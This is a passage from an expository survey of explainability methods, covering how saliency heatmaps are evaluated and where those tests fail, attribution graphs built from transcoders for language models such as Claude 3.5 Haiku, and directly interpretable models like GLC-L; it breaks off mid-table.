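A heatmap highlights pixels without identifying the concept they represent. In the boat photograph from the survey by Kovalerchuk and colleagues, the pixels that a viewer recognises as a mast also form a pole and a thin upright edge, and the network may respond to any of these. Pasting a flagpole into a picture of an empty sea would test this better than studying the heatmap more closely. Kovalerchuk and colleagues add that all heatmap methods look alike to end users, who can only judge how well the heatmap separates a horse from its background. For this reason, they call the heatmap an incomplete explanation.

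Heatmaps also omit relations between parts. Suppose one network labels an image a face if two dark spots lie above a third, and another does so if there are three dark spots in any arrangement. Both heatmaps highlight three spots. If we turned the image upside down, only the second network would still label it a face.

A heatmap also rarely shows which alternative class the prediction is being compared with. The survey reproduces three heatmaps of a handwritten 3 from work by Samek and colleagues. One is random, one covers the whole digit, and one concentrates on the parts that distinguish a 3 from an 8 or a 9. The second separates the digit from the background well but doesn't show why the digit isn't an 8. The third does, but the pixels it highlights matter much less for telling a 3 from a 2. Gradient methods can easily include the alternative by computing the gradient of the difference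 between the two class scores instead of one score.

Measuring the quality of such a contrasting heatmap is harder. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) criticises an existing score because it relies on a threshold and assumes that most pixels have zero heat. Transformer heatmaps often have some heat everywhere.

### When either of two inputs is enough

The function f = max(x₁, x₂) equals 1 at the point (1, 1). If deleting an input means setting it to 0, deleting x₁ leaves max(0, 1) = 1, and deleting x₂ also leaves 1. Deleting one input at a time therefore gives both a heat of zero, although together they determine the output completely.

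| | max(x₁, x₂) | min(x₁, x₂) | (x₁ + x₂)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output at (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Drop after deleting x₁ | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Drop after deleting x₂ | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Drop after deleting both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each input | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Shapley values at least give both inputs some credit, but they make the three models look the same. The gradient of the maximum doesn't exist at (1, 1). At (1.01, 1), it is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, as if the second input were irrelevant.

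The same thing happens in a photograph with two boats. Blanking either one leaves the answer as "boat", so neither gets much heat. Blanking patches in pairs would reveal the problem, but an image of 196 patches has 19,110 pairs, and the method would still fail with three boats.

### Randomising the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a network's learned weights with random numbers and computed the heatmaps again. A heatmap that shows what a network has learned should change when those weights are replaced. They randomised the layers cumulatively from output to input, which took 17 steps for Inception v3, a network trained on labelled photographs. They also randomised single layers on their own. In a separate test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained small networks until they matched more than 95% of the shuffled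 labels, which is possible only by memorising them.

Gradient and Grad-CAM heatmaps changed as more of the network was randomized, but heatmaps from Guided Backpropagation, and from its product with Grad-CAM, stayed the same. Results were mixed for Integrated Gradients and for the product of gradient and input. People could still make out the bird in these heatmaps after several steps of randomization, and the ranking of pixels by absolute heat stayed similar. But with the plus and minus signs kept, the correlation fell to about zero almost immediately.

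The bird survives because both methods multiply by the input. In a digit image that is four fifths black, with black as the baseline, every such heatmap is zero on the same four fifths, whatever the weights are. (For a linear model with weights w, Adebayo and colleagues give the Integrated Gradients heatmap as half of (x − x̄)·w. The correct value has no half, but their argument doesn't depend on it.)

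They also showed how even a random network can produce a heatmap of outlines. In a network with one convolutional layer, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the units around it are active. The pattern of active units is the same throughout a uniform area and changes at an edge. An edge detector, which uses no network, produced pictures very similar to some of the heatmaps.

Later researchers questioned what these failures showed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the test with eight methods, and every method that leaves the gradients unmodified responded to random weights. For Integrated Gradients, the rank correlation was close to zero once the last layer was random. This suggests that the earlier failures came partly from drawing heatmaps without their signs.

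*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that whether a method passes the test depends on the task. Its images contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and each network learned to name only one of them. This time Guided Backpropagation passed, because the trained network's heatmap picked out the relevant object and a random network's heatmap didn't. In a photograph of a single bird, a heatmap of everything noticeable may look the same as a heatmap of what affects the network's answer.

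Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to ranking methods by how much their heatmaps change. The usual measure of similarity between heatmaps A and B, called SSIM, contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of two matching patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Two heatmaps of independent noise have a covariance of zero. With variances of 0.05 and C = 0.0009, the factor is about 0.009, a nearly perfect result for this test. A program that ignores the network and draws fresh noise each time would beat any real method.

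Their second objection concerns randomising only the upper layers. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, so a faithful heatmap must give that area low values both before and after the randomisation. Binder and colleagues also randomised one layer of ResNet-34, which has connections that bypass layers, and the new class scores were still clearly correlated with the original ones. A faithful heatmap should then change only a little, and a noisier one would score better because it changes more.

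These objections count against using the test to rank methods and against randomising only some of the weights. A method that draws the same heatmap after every weight is randomised is still flawed, and Binder and colleagues accept that a good heatmap must depend on the weights. The test is most useful as a pass-or-fail check with all weights randomised, the signs kept and at least two objects in each image.

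### Deleting what the heatmap marks

A deletion test changes the image but not the network. Samek and colleagues were among the first to propose one, and Petsiuk and colleagues made two versions popular. In the deletion version, a program removes parts of the image, hottest first, and records the class score after each step. In the insertion version, it starts from an empty or blurred image and restores the parts in the same order. If the heatmap is good, the score should fall quickly during deletion and rise quickly during insertion.

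*What Helps---and What Hurts* (2026) applies the idea to transformers that cut an image into 196 patches. The program sets the patches to zero one by one, once from most to least important and once in reverse, and computes the area under each curve. Faithfulness is the second area minus the first.

| Method, ImageNet | Least important first | Most important first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.474 | 0.205 | 0.269 |
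| LRP | 0.514 | 0.174 | 0.340 |
| AGCAM | 0.530 | 0.161 | 0.369 |
| BiCAM, the paper's own method | 0.548 | 0.165 | 0.382 |

BiCAM scores better on the difference, but AGCAM is slightly better at finding the patches whose removal hurts most. A paper that reported only one of the two curves could rank either method first, depending on which one it chose. Papers also differ in what they mean by "deletion". *DAVE* (2026) uses it for removing the least important pixels first, so a slow fall is good.

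The curves depend only on the order of the pixels. A heatmap with values of 0.99 and 0.01 gets the same area under the curve as one with 0.51 and 0.49, though a viewer would draw very different conclusions from them. For the maximum of two inputs, both orders give the same curve (1, then 1, then 0), so a heatmap that marks one input gets the same score as one that marks the other.

The main objection is that deletion creates images unlike anything in the training data. After 60 patches are blacked out, the score may drop because the network has never seen such an image, rather than because those patches mattered. Taking the difference between the two deletion orders helps somewhat, since damage that depends only on the number of missing patches cancels out. The difference still includes damage that depends on how the patches are arranged, and one large hole may affect a network differently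 from 60 scattered ones.

Binder and colleagues filled the gaps with patches from a blurred copy of the image, which are less strange than black. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its scores over black, mean-coloured and blurred replacements. Averaging makes the result depend less on one arbitrary choice, but reporting the scores for each replacement separately would show whether that choice changes which method scores best.

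*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) reports that earlier scores often fail to distinguish real heatmaps from random ones. Many deletion scores may have this problem because they rely on unnatural inputs. One test the paper examined crops the image to the smallest rectangle around the pixels the heatmap rates highest and checks whether the network still gives the same answer. This test clearly separated real methods from random heatmaps only for a vision transformer.

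An absurd heatmap can do well on a related score, average drop. In the procedure *Learn to Rank* describes, the program multiplies the image by the heatmap, scaled from 0 to 1, and measures how much confidence the network loses. A heatmap that is 1 everywhere leaves the image unchanged, so the drop is zero, which is a perfect score. Poppi and colleagues built a deliberately wrong heatmap called Fake-CAM, which can outperform leading methods on existing scores, according to the review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025).

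### Retraining after the deletion

Hooker and colleagues answered the objection about strange images in 2019 with a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They delete the hottest pixels from all the images and train a new network on the damaged ones, so that images with gaps are normal input for it. If its accuracy drops sharply, the deleted pixels carried information about the class that the network couldn't get from the remaining pixels. Several heatmap methods were about as good as a random ranking, according to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), an article on testing heatmaps of breast MRI scans.

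Because of the retraining, however, the test measures a different network. Suppose two pixels always have the same value, and the original network uses only the first. A faithful heatmap marks the first pixel. When that pixel is deleted, the retrained network learns to use the second and is just as accurate, so the faithful heatmap looks worthless. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are nearly equal, so this problem is not rare. ROAR is a reasonable way to find out which pixels in the data carry information about the class, but someone who wants to know why a hospital's network flagged a particular scan needs a test of that network.

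Retraining has another weakness when the program fills every gap with one colour. If the heatmap follows the outline of a bird, the deletion leaves a bird-shaped hole that the new network can learn to recognise. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* notes that fixed fill values can distort results in this kind of test, and that this led to ROAD, which uses replacements closer to natural images. Replacements that match their surroundings hide the hole better, but they may also restore what the program was supposed to delete. For example, a deleted patch of fur surrounded by fur may be filled with fur again.

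### Planting the answer

In an artificial data set, the experimenter decides what determines the class and so knows which parts of an image the heatmap should highlight. The images with a digit and a shape are one such data set, and CLEVR-XAI and FunnyBirds are larger ones made of computer-generated pictures.

The grid pointing game does something similar with real photographs. It arranges several images of different classes in a grid, computes the heatmap for one class and measures what share of the heat falls in that class's cell. With four images, a uniform heatmap scores 25%. Attention rollout can succeed only by luck, since it gives the same heatmap for all four classes. *DAVE* applies this test to ordinary transformers and to B-cos networks, which are easier to explain by design and serve as a strong baseline.

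But planting an object in the image doesn't guarantee that the network uses it. A network may recognise boats by the water around them. This is harmless in the grid, since the water is in the same cell as the boat, but a test that required heat on the boat itself would have the same flaw as a radiologist's approval. Experimenters can avoid this problem by making the planted object the only clue and keeping only networks that learned the task perfectly. *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (2025) does this with data built from logical relations. Among networks with 100% accuracy, it ranks Integrated Gradients, a combination of LRP and rollout, and plain attention best overall, though many methods' rankings varied between measures.

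Even when a network classifies perfectly, the experimenter may not know exactly which features it used. If the class is "x₁ or x₂" and both are present, the network may check them in either order, and the experimenter knows only that at least one matters. Artificial tasks are also much simpler than photographs, so a method that succeeds on them may still fail on a chest scan, though one that fails on them is unlikely to do better there.

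### Current vision and vision-language models

Most of the evidence about heatmaps comes from convolutional networks, many of which have since been replaced by vision transformers. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 heatmap methods on eight networks under the same conditions. The criteria were faithfulness, location of the heat, stability under small changes to the image, compactness and computing time. The rankings from convolutional networks did not reliably carry over to transformers. However, the paper's table classes seven of the eight networks as transformers, so the comparison between the two types apparently rests on a single convolutional network.

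Grad-CAM and a variant of it scored highest for locating the object on the convolutional network and most transformers, but did poorly on transformers with linear attention, which takes less computation than standard attention. Their high scores were largely due to the usual test, which checks whether the hottest point lies inside a rectangle around the object. If the rectangle takes up 60% of the photograph, a point chosen at random passes 60% of the time. Most of the advantage disappeared when Nishankar and colleagues checked the heat against the object's exact outline.

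Attention rollout was the most consistently stable method, but it did poorly on location. Its heatmaps don't depend on the class, which makes stability easy to achieve, and a blank heatmap would be even more stable. The program could compute rollout for only one of the seven transformers, so the finding comes from a single model.

For one of their two faithfulness scores, they blank random sets of pixels and correlate the heat on those pixels with the drop in the output. This score hardly distinguished the 13 methods, perhaps because blanking scattered pixels changes the output too little to measure. A study that used only this score would have found all the methods about equally good.

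Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, are harder to explain because the answer takes many steps. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) scored eight methods on MMStar, a set of questions about images. Its own method, VTRACE, came first on questions that the model answered correctly, with an insertion score of 0.603 and a deletion score of 0.344. AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers, came second with 0.560 and 0.380. VTRACE also had the highest insertion score on wrong answers, 0.591, which matters because people most want an explanation when the answer is wrong. Results in medicine are less encouraging, as the failures in *Attention Without Grounding* showed.

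### Whether the scores agree

*Tracing the Evidence* reports insertion and deletion under two scoring schemes, RISE and MAS. For correct answers, the four rankings of the eight methods have rank correlations between 0.76 and 0.98. VTRACE is first in all four, and the same two methods are last. Attention rollout ranges from third to sixth place, and AttnLRP from second to fifth.

This is better agreement than the literature would suggest. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* compares rankings from ROAR, ROAD, insertion and deletion and finds that they usually differ. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports that Tomsett and colleagues found only weak correlations between popular faithfulness scores, and that the method ranked first on one score often came last on another. The randomisation and deletion tests also disagree. When Binder and colleagues blurred patches of the image,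 Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the gradient and Integrated Gradients, but Guided Backpropagation does badly on the randomisation test.

A plausible explanation for that last conflict is that Guided Backpropagation tends to outline objects, which networks often use. Its heatmap may therefore be a good guess about any competent network without reflecting this one in particular. Such a heatmap can do well on a deletion test but fail a randomisation test, because it changes little when the network's weights are randomised.

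The four scores in *Tracing the Evidence* probably agree closely because they are variations on one procedure, applied to one set of questions. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* lists choices that can change a result even within a single procedure, including the size of the deleted pieces, what replaces them, and whether the test tracks the score of the predicted class or of the correct one. If a network calls a benign lesion malignant, this last choice determines whether the test measures evidence for "malignant" or for "benign".

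Someone who publishes a heatmap should therefore fix these choices before seeing the results and report at least one test of each type. Running the same tests on a random heatmap, a uniform one and the output of an edge detector takes almost no extra work. If any of these does as well as the real heatmap, the score is no evidence for the heatmap. Passing the tests doesn't show that the heatmap helps anyone. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) found that deletion, insertion and a third faithfulness score all predicted practical usefulness poorly.

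### What no complete and linear method can do

Some heatmaps fail because of a mathematical limit. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) covers methods with two properties that the methods' inventors advertised as strengths. A method is complete if the heat of all the inputs adds up to the model's output minus the average output over a baseline. It is linear if, in a model that only adds up separate effects, each input gets the heat it would get on its own. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties.

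A model with one input shows the problem. Let the baseline be 0 and the case be x = 1. Completeness requires the heat to be f(1) − f(0). Suppose three models all have f(0) = f(1) = 5, but the first is rising steeply at 1, the second is falling steeply there, and the third is 5 everywhere. All three get a heat of zero, so a user can't tell from it whether raising x would raise the output. For many inputs, the proof uses models that depend on only one of them, and linearity reduces the problem to this case.

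The theorem needs two assumptions. The baseline must include values outside the range around the case that the user is asking about, as a black image normally does. And the possible models must be flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the case with simple straight pieces farther away, which neural networks of reasonable size are. Now let sensitivity be the chance that a user detects some behaviour when the model has it, and specificity the chance of correctly reporting its absence, both for the least favourable model. For any rule based only on the heat,

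specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss achieves 0.5 for both, and no rule can improve on that trade-off.

Trained networks may not be the least favourable ones, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tables and three sets of small images, with ten trained networks for each. They used each method to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance in almost every test. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but every method was near chance on images. The image result is weaker than it looks, because the experiments changed one pixel at a time, while people read heatmaps by regions. The theorem, however, extends to groups of inputs.

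*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint with a similar title, proves a different result, about ranking correlated attributes when equally accurate models can rely on different ones. If one model uses the first of two near-copies and another uses the second, a faithful ranking has to change between the models, so it can't also be stable. The solution is to leave such attributes tied. Neighbouring pixels are also near-copies, which is a reason to assign heat to regions instead of single pixels.

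Bilodeau and colleagues leave several things possible. For a linear model, the usual methods are reliable. For a small enough change of an input, the plain gradient gives the right answer, whereas complete and linear methods can still fail. And anyone who can run the model can simply try the change in question. If the output can't change faster than L times the input, and the user wants to detect a change of at least ε somewhere within a range δ, then n random trials succeed with probability

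1 − (1 − 2ε/(L·δ))ⁿ

and never raise a false alarm. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five trials on one pixel give about 92%. For ten pixels that may vary together, such as a small watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues put the number at roughly 20,000, and it keeps growing exponentially with more pixels. An auditor who suspects that a network relies on a hospital's watermark rarely needs all those combinations. Replacing the mark with plausible background on a few hundred scans, and adding it to a few hundred others, tests the suspicion directly.

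## Graphs of a language model's internal steps

A heatmap shows which parts of an input affected the output, but not the steps the network took in between. An attribution graph is an attempt to draw those steps for a language model, a network that continues a text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Each node stands for a token, a pattern the model has detected or a possible output, and each arrow shows how much one node contributed to another. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic developed the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), using an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a frontier model at the time.

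The full graph is far too large to read. Around 100 features (nodes that represent detected patterns) are active at each token, so a 20-token prompt has about 2,000 active features and nearly two million pairs of them. Transparency and similar remedies for clutter can't make that many arrows readable, so most of the graph has to be left out.

### Replacing parts of the network

Each layer of a language model has two main components. Attention moves information from one token's position to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes the information at each position. The neurons in an MLP usually respond to several unrelated things, so a graph of neurons would have nodes that nobody could label with a single meaning.

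Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a substitute for the MLPs. It is based on transcoders, which *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) describes as imitating an MLP's outputs from its inputs. A transcoder is trained to imitate accurately while using few features at once, which tends to produce features that people can interpret. A per-layer transcoder imitates a single MLP. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads from one layer but can contribute to the outputs of that layer and all later ones.

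The substitutes imitate the original models imperfectly. The largest substitute for the 18-layer model had a reconstruction error of about 11.5%, and the largest for Haiku had an error of 21.7%. When the substitute ran in place of the 18-layer model's MLPs, its most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of test cases. The test used only tokens that the original had predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the figure would probably be higher if the test included easier tokens.

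Substitutes for image models have similar problems. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports that a vision model performs close to normal when the substitute replaces only late layers, but worse when it replaces every layer and image patch. In *DifFRACT* (2026), an image generator with substitutes for all 32 of its MLPs got the composition and most objects right, but not textures and small objects.

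For each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct the substitute by adding back whatever it missed. They also freeze the factors that rescale the signals and the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on the others. The corrected substitute gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt. This isn't evidence that the two work the same way, because the correction would make any substitute match.

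Freezing these parts makes the contributions simple to calculate. The arrow from feature s to feature t has the value

A(s→t) = (activity of s) · (weight from s to t)

A feature with an activity of 3 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 1.5. The contributions to a feature add up to its total input, and the feature is active if that input exceeds a threshold.

In one example, the model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for writing D, A and G in the right position, and from there to the output. "National" has little influence in the graph, perhaps because it acts mainly through attention.

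### Scoring what the substitute misses

The corrections appear in the graph as error nodes. These have outgoing arrows but no incoming ones, so a reader can't trace a path back past them. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a garbled request for malware, almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show how the model had recognised the request as one to refuse.

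*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) describes two scores that measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. Completeness is the share of each node's input that comes from features or tokens instead of error nodes, averaged across nodes with more weight on those that influence the output more. Replacement is the share of influence on the output that can be traced all the way back to the tokens through features.

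To compute influence, a program ignores the signs of the contributions and rescales each node's inputs so that they add up to 1. If the matrix A contains these shares, the influence along paths of every length is

B = A + A² + A³ + …

Suppose the output gets 60% of its input from feature X and 40% from feature Y. X gets half its input from a token and half from an error node, while Y gets all its input from the token. The token's influence is 0.6·0.5 + 0.4·1 = 0.7 and the error node's is 0.6·0.5 = 0.3, so the replacement score is 0.7. The completeness score is a weighted average of the share of each node's input that doesn't come from error nodes. That share is 1 for the output (weight 1), 0.5 for X (weight 0.6) and 1 for Y (weight 0.4), so the score is (1 + 0.3 + 0.4)/2 = 0.85.

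A graph can therefore score much higher on one measure than on the other. For a prompt that the small model completed with "telephone", the cross-layer transcoder's graph scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, while the per-layer version's graph scored 0.78 and 0.37.

The scores also don't always improve when the substitute imitates the model better. In a joint review on the website Neuronpedia, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations report training a substitute further so that its predictions came closer to the original model's. The gap between the predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20 on the usual measure, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs*, the features with the best completeness and replacement scores on 300 conversations had a slightly larger reconstruction error than another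 set.

### Pruning, and the sum of many weak paths

Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes by their influence on the output and keep the top ones until these account for about 80% of the total. They then prune the arrows between the remaining nodes, keeping about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the arrows. To score a pruned graph, they count the deleted nodes as errors. For another acronym prompt, they varied the threshold for nodes:

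| Influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The threshold should apply to total influence, not to single arrows. Suppose the output's score is 10. One strong feature contributes 4, and 60 weak features contribute 0.1 each, or 6 together. Deleting every contribution below 0.2 leaves one feature and only 4 of the 10 points. The graph then makes the score seem to have a single cause, although the score would still be 6 without that feature.

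The 80% rule keeps the strong feature and 40 of the weak ones, which together contribute 8 points. This avoids the worst loss, but the graph now has 41 features. Which 20 weak features to delete is also arbitrary, because they are all equal. Together, the deleted features contribute half as much as the strong one.

If all 60 weak features represent the same concept, combining them first would give a single node with a weight of 6, the largest in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues prune before they combine nodes, so a concept spread over many features may lose some of its weight or disappear. This could easily happen, because transcoders often split one concept among many features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active in all of them. Features also tended to be more specific in larger transcoders.

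Influence rankings also ignore signs, so a feature that contributes +5 and one that contributes −5 both rank as highly influential even though they cancel out. Scoring a pruned graph can instead hide contributions that cancel. Lindsey and colleagues add each deleted contribution to the error node at the same layer and position before taking absolute values, so deleted contributions of +3 and −3 from the same layer and position to the same feature add nothing to the measured error.

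### Grouping and labelling the nodes

A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, so Ameisen and colleagues combine related features by hand into "supernodes". In the acronym example, they group three features that respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts, because only the initial D matters for this prompt. A different question might need different groups, and no automatic method the researchers tried could make all the groupings they needed.

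The simple diagrams in the paper show only selected groups of features. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the model's behaviour these diagrams explain, because the diagrams leave out necessary but "boring" parts, such as features that recognise a maths problem. A completeness score of 0.70 for a pruned graph therefore doesn't apply to the diagram drawn from it.

People usually label a feature after looking at texts in which it is active. Ameisen and colleagues checked such labels for addition by running every problem with two numbers from 0 to 99 to see exactly when each feature was active, and found they had made numerous mistakes. For example, they had labeled one feature "the sum ends in 5" because of what followed it in the texts, but it represented "one number ends in 6 and the other in 9", which excludes 7 + 8. They expect labels to be worse for vaguer concepts,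 such as different kinds of refusal, where nobody can list all the cases.

*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) automates the grouping of features. As a useful control, it compares the effect of changing a labelled group with that of changing the same number of random ungrouped features in each layer. It also reports how much influence runs through grouped features, which at least measures what the grouping leaves out.

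### Changing a feature and watching the model

Researchers can test a graph by changing a feature in the original model and checking whether later features and the output respond as the graph predicts. This resembles a deletion test on an image, except that the change happens inside the network. Ameisen and colleagues usually reverse the sign of every feature's activity in a group, so an activity of 3 becomes −3.

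The graph for 36 + 59 has one path for the last digit and others for the rough size of the sum. Reversing the features for a last digit of 6 disrupted the last-digit path but left the size paths mostly intact, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. It looks as if the model used the 9 twice, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. By the same reasoning, reversing the features for 9 should have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. These results support the separation between the last-digit and size paths better than they support any simple account of how the model computes the last digit.

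In a broader test on 20 prompts, they switched off features one at a time and measured the effects on later ones. The influence shown in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. A feature's influence also predicted its effect on the output better than its activity or its direct arrow to the output did.

These results make the graphs look somewhat more reliable than they are. With attention frozen, a direct arrow is almost certain to pass the test, because the test repeats nearly the same calculation that produced the arrow. Only effects that travel through several features really test the graph. The researchers also typically chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect, and they often had to change features by unnaturally large amounts. In the acronym example, reversing the single feature for the letter A had only a minor effect on the output. The effect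 became noticeable when they set the feature to −5 times its original activity.

They also made the same change in the original model and the corrected substitute and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions). The differences grew considerably over further layers, particularly in the size of the effects. Larger transcoders did slightly worse, even though they reconstructed the model's activity better. An arrow between neighbouring layers is therefore more trustworthy than a long chain of arrows.

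### When attention does the work

A graph built with frozen attention patterns shows what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes some graphs "essentially useless". For example, when a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends at "Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The graph traces this answer to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show that the model attended to that token because it follows "Aunt".

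The same thing happens with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to the tokens of option B but doesn't show how the model determined that 1945 was correct. The interventions can't reveal this gap because they also freeze attention. A high completeness score can't reveal it either, because completeness takes the attention patterns as given.

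The graph also normally leaves out inactive features. Haiku has "can't answer" features that stay off when it recognises a name. To explain why it makes up an answer, you need to know what switched them off. Comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented "Michael Batkin" shows which features to add to the graph.

### What other groups found

Anthropic released free software for making these graphs alongside *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). EleutherAI and the company Goodfire wrote their own versions. Lindsey and colleagues report that such replications reproduced many of the original findings, though with some missing pieces and some nodes that could not be interpreted. For the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", a graph of the small model Gemma-2-2B shows one path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and another directly from Dallas to Austin.

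*CLT-Forge* (2026), another open implementation, reports a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness of about 0.95 on two small models, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. These scores are evidence that the software works, but they aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's because the models and prompts differed.

Lindsey and colleagues also warn that transcoders can "shatter" a model's geometry. Other researchers found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry, but an attribution graph of addition shows separate features for combinations of digits. Both descriptions may predict the same answers, but only the helix suggests one general method. A graph also covers just one prompt, so it can show how the model computed 57 + 39 but not directly how it adds numbers in general.

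### Substitutes that skip steps

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests the substitute, a cross-layer transcoder, on a tiny network whose method is known. The network has four true-or-false inputs, a, b, c and d. Its first layer checks whether a differs from b and whether c differs from d, and its second layer checks whether both are true. The trained transcoder got all 16 input combinations right without using any second-layer features. Four of its first-layer features each detected one of the four combinations whose answer is "true" and wrote the final answer directly. A graph made from the transcoder would show one step where the network takes two.

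The training penalty encourages this because it is lower when an early feature writes to many layers than when later layers have features of their own. The penalty depends on the combined length of everything a feature writes, and lengths in separate layers combine as in Pythagoras's theorem. A feature that writes with length 1 to each of four layers has a combined length of √4 = 2, while four separate features that each write with length 1 to one layer have a total of 4. The actual penalty also levels off for large values.

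Evidence from real language models is less direct, because nobody knows the true steps in these models. In a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later ones, while per-layer transcoders trained in the same way had similar numbers in every layer. In graphs of Gemma-2-2B made with a cross-layer transcoder, nearly all the contributions to the output came from the first two layers, whereas graphs made with per-layer transcoders spread them fairly evenly across layers. The two Gemma transcoders came from different projects, so differences in training may explain part of this contrast.

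Such a shortcut matters to someone checking whether a model works through a problem or recalls a memorised answer, because they need to know whether the intermediate step exists. One reader of the article objected that a shortcut matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, which is reasonable for someone who only wants to predict the output.

The finding also casts doubt on an advertised strength of cross-layer transcoders, that they make graphs easier to read by shortening the paths. On one prompt about capitals, the average path from the tokens to the output had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer ones. Some of the missing steps probably repeated the same feature in successive layers. But Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that features for Copenhagen and Denmark seemed to reinforce each other in the per-layer graph, and that the cross-layer graph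 hides this. A sensible check is to draw both graphs and intervene on any step that appears in only one of them, although per-layer transcoders can be unfaithful too.

### Attempts at repair

Some newer methods add attention to the graph, but nobody had reproduced them on open models when Lindsey and colleagues wrote their review. Changing the penalty might discourage shortcuts. Another reader of the article on unfaithful circuits tried this in a transcoder for Qwen 3, separately penalising what a feature writes to each layer, and saw little difference in how active features were spread over the layers.

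Lindsey and colleagues recommend starting with about five to ten times as many active features as the final graph should have, then pruning. For a given final number of nodes, this kept more of the influence than either training a very sparse transcoder or pruning much more heavily.

*Sparsely-connected cross-layer transcoders* instead limits the connections during training, so that each feature depends on only a few earlier ones. In preliminary results, many of the features and connections seemed interpretable, but fewer connections meant a larger reconstruction error. The weak connections are still missing, but the substitute has to work without them, so its error already includes the effect of losing them before anyone draws a graph.

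## Building a model that can be read directly

Heatmaps, importance charts and attribution graphs are separate from the model they describe, so someone has to check whether they describe it correctly. That check is unnecessary if the model itself consists of parts that a domain expert can read. Kovalerchuk and colleagues call such a model internally interpreted and give as examples logical rules and decision trees, in which a case's path through the tree is both the computation and the explanation.

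An expert's objections are also more useful when the model is readable. If a doctor rejects a rule in such a model, the objection applies to the model itself, because the model uses that rule, and correcting it changes what the model does. When a radiologist rejects a heatmap, the fault may lie in the heatmap or in the network.

The usual argument against readable models is that they are less accurate. Kovalerchuk and colleagues dispute this and cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argued in 2019 that a model can be both readable and accurate. *RuleExplorer* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a trade-off, at least in models that combine many decision trees. The large number of rules that makes these models accurate also makes them hard to understand. The evidence so far supports Rudin's position for a small medical table and the opposite position for images.

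### A linear model drawn as a chain

GLC-L, the plot that Dovhalets and colleagues turned into images for a neural network, began as a way to draw a linear model and improve it by eye. Kovalerchuk and Dovhalets designed it to work as follows:

1. Divide all the weights by the largest one (ignoring its sign), so that each new weight k lies between −1 and 1.
2. Give each attribute an axis at the angle whose cosine is its weight, Q = arccos k.
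3. Draw each value of a case as a segment of that length, parallel to its axis and starting where the previous segment ended.
4. Compare the horizontal position of the chain's end with a threshold, which decides the class.

The survey's example is the case (1, 0.8, 1.2, 1). If the four axes are at 60°, 0°, 90° and 45°, the weights are 0.5, 1, 0 and 0.71.

| Attribute | Length | Angle | Movement to the right | End of the chain |
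|---|---|---|---|---|
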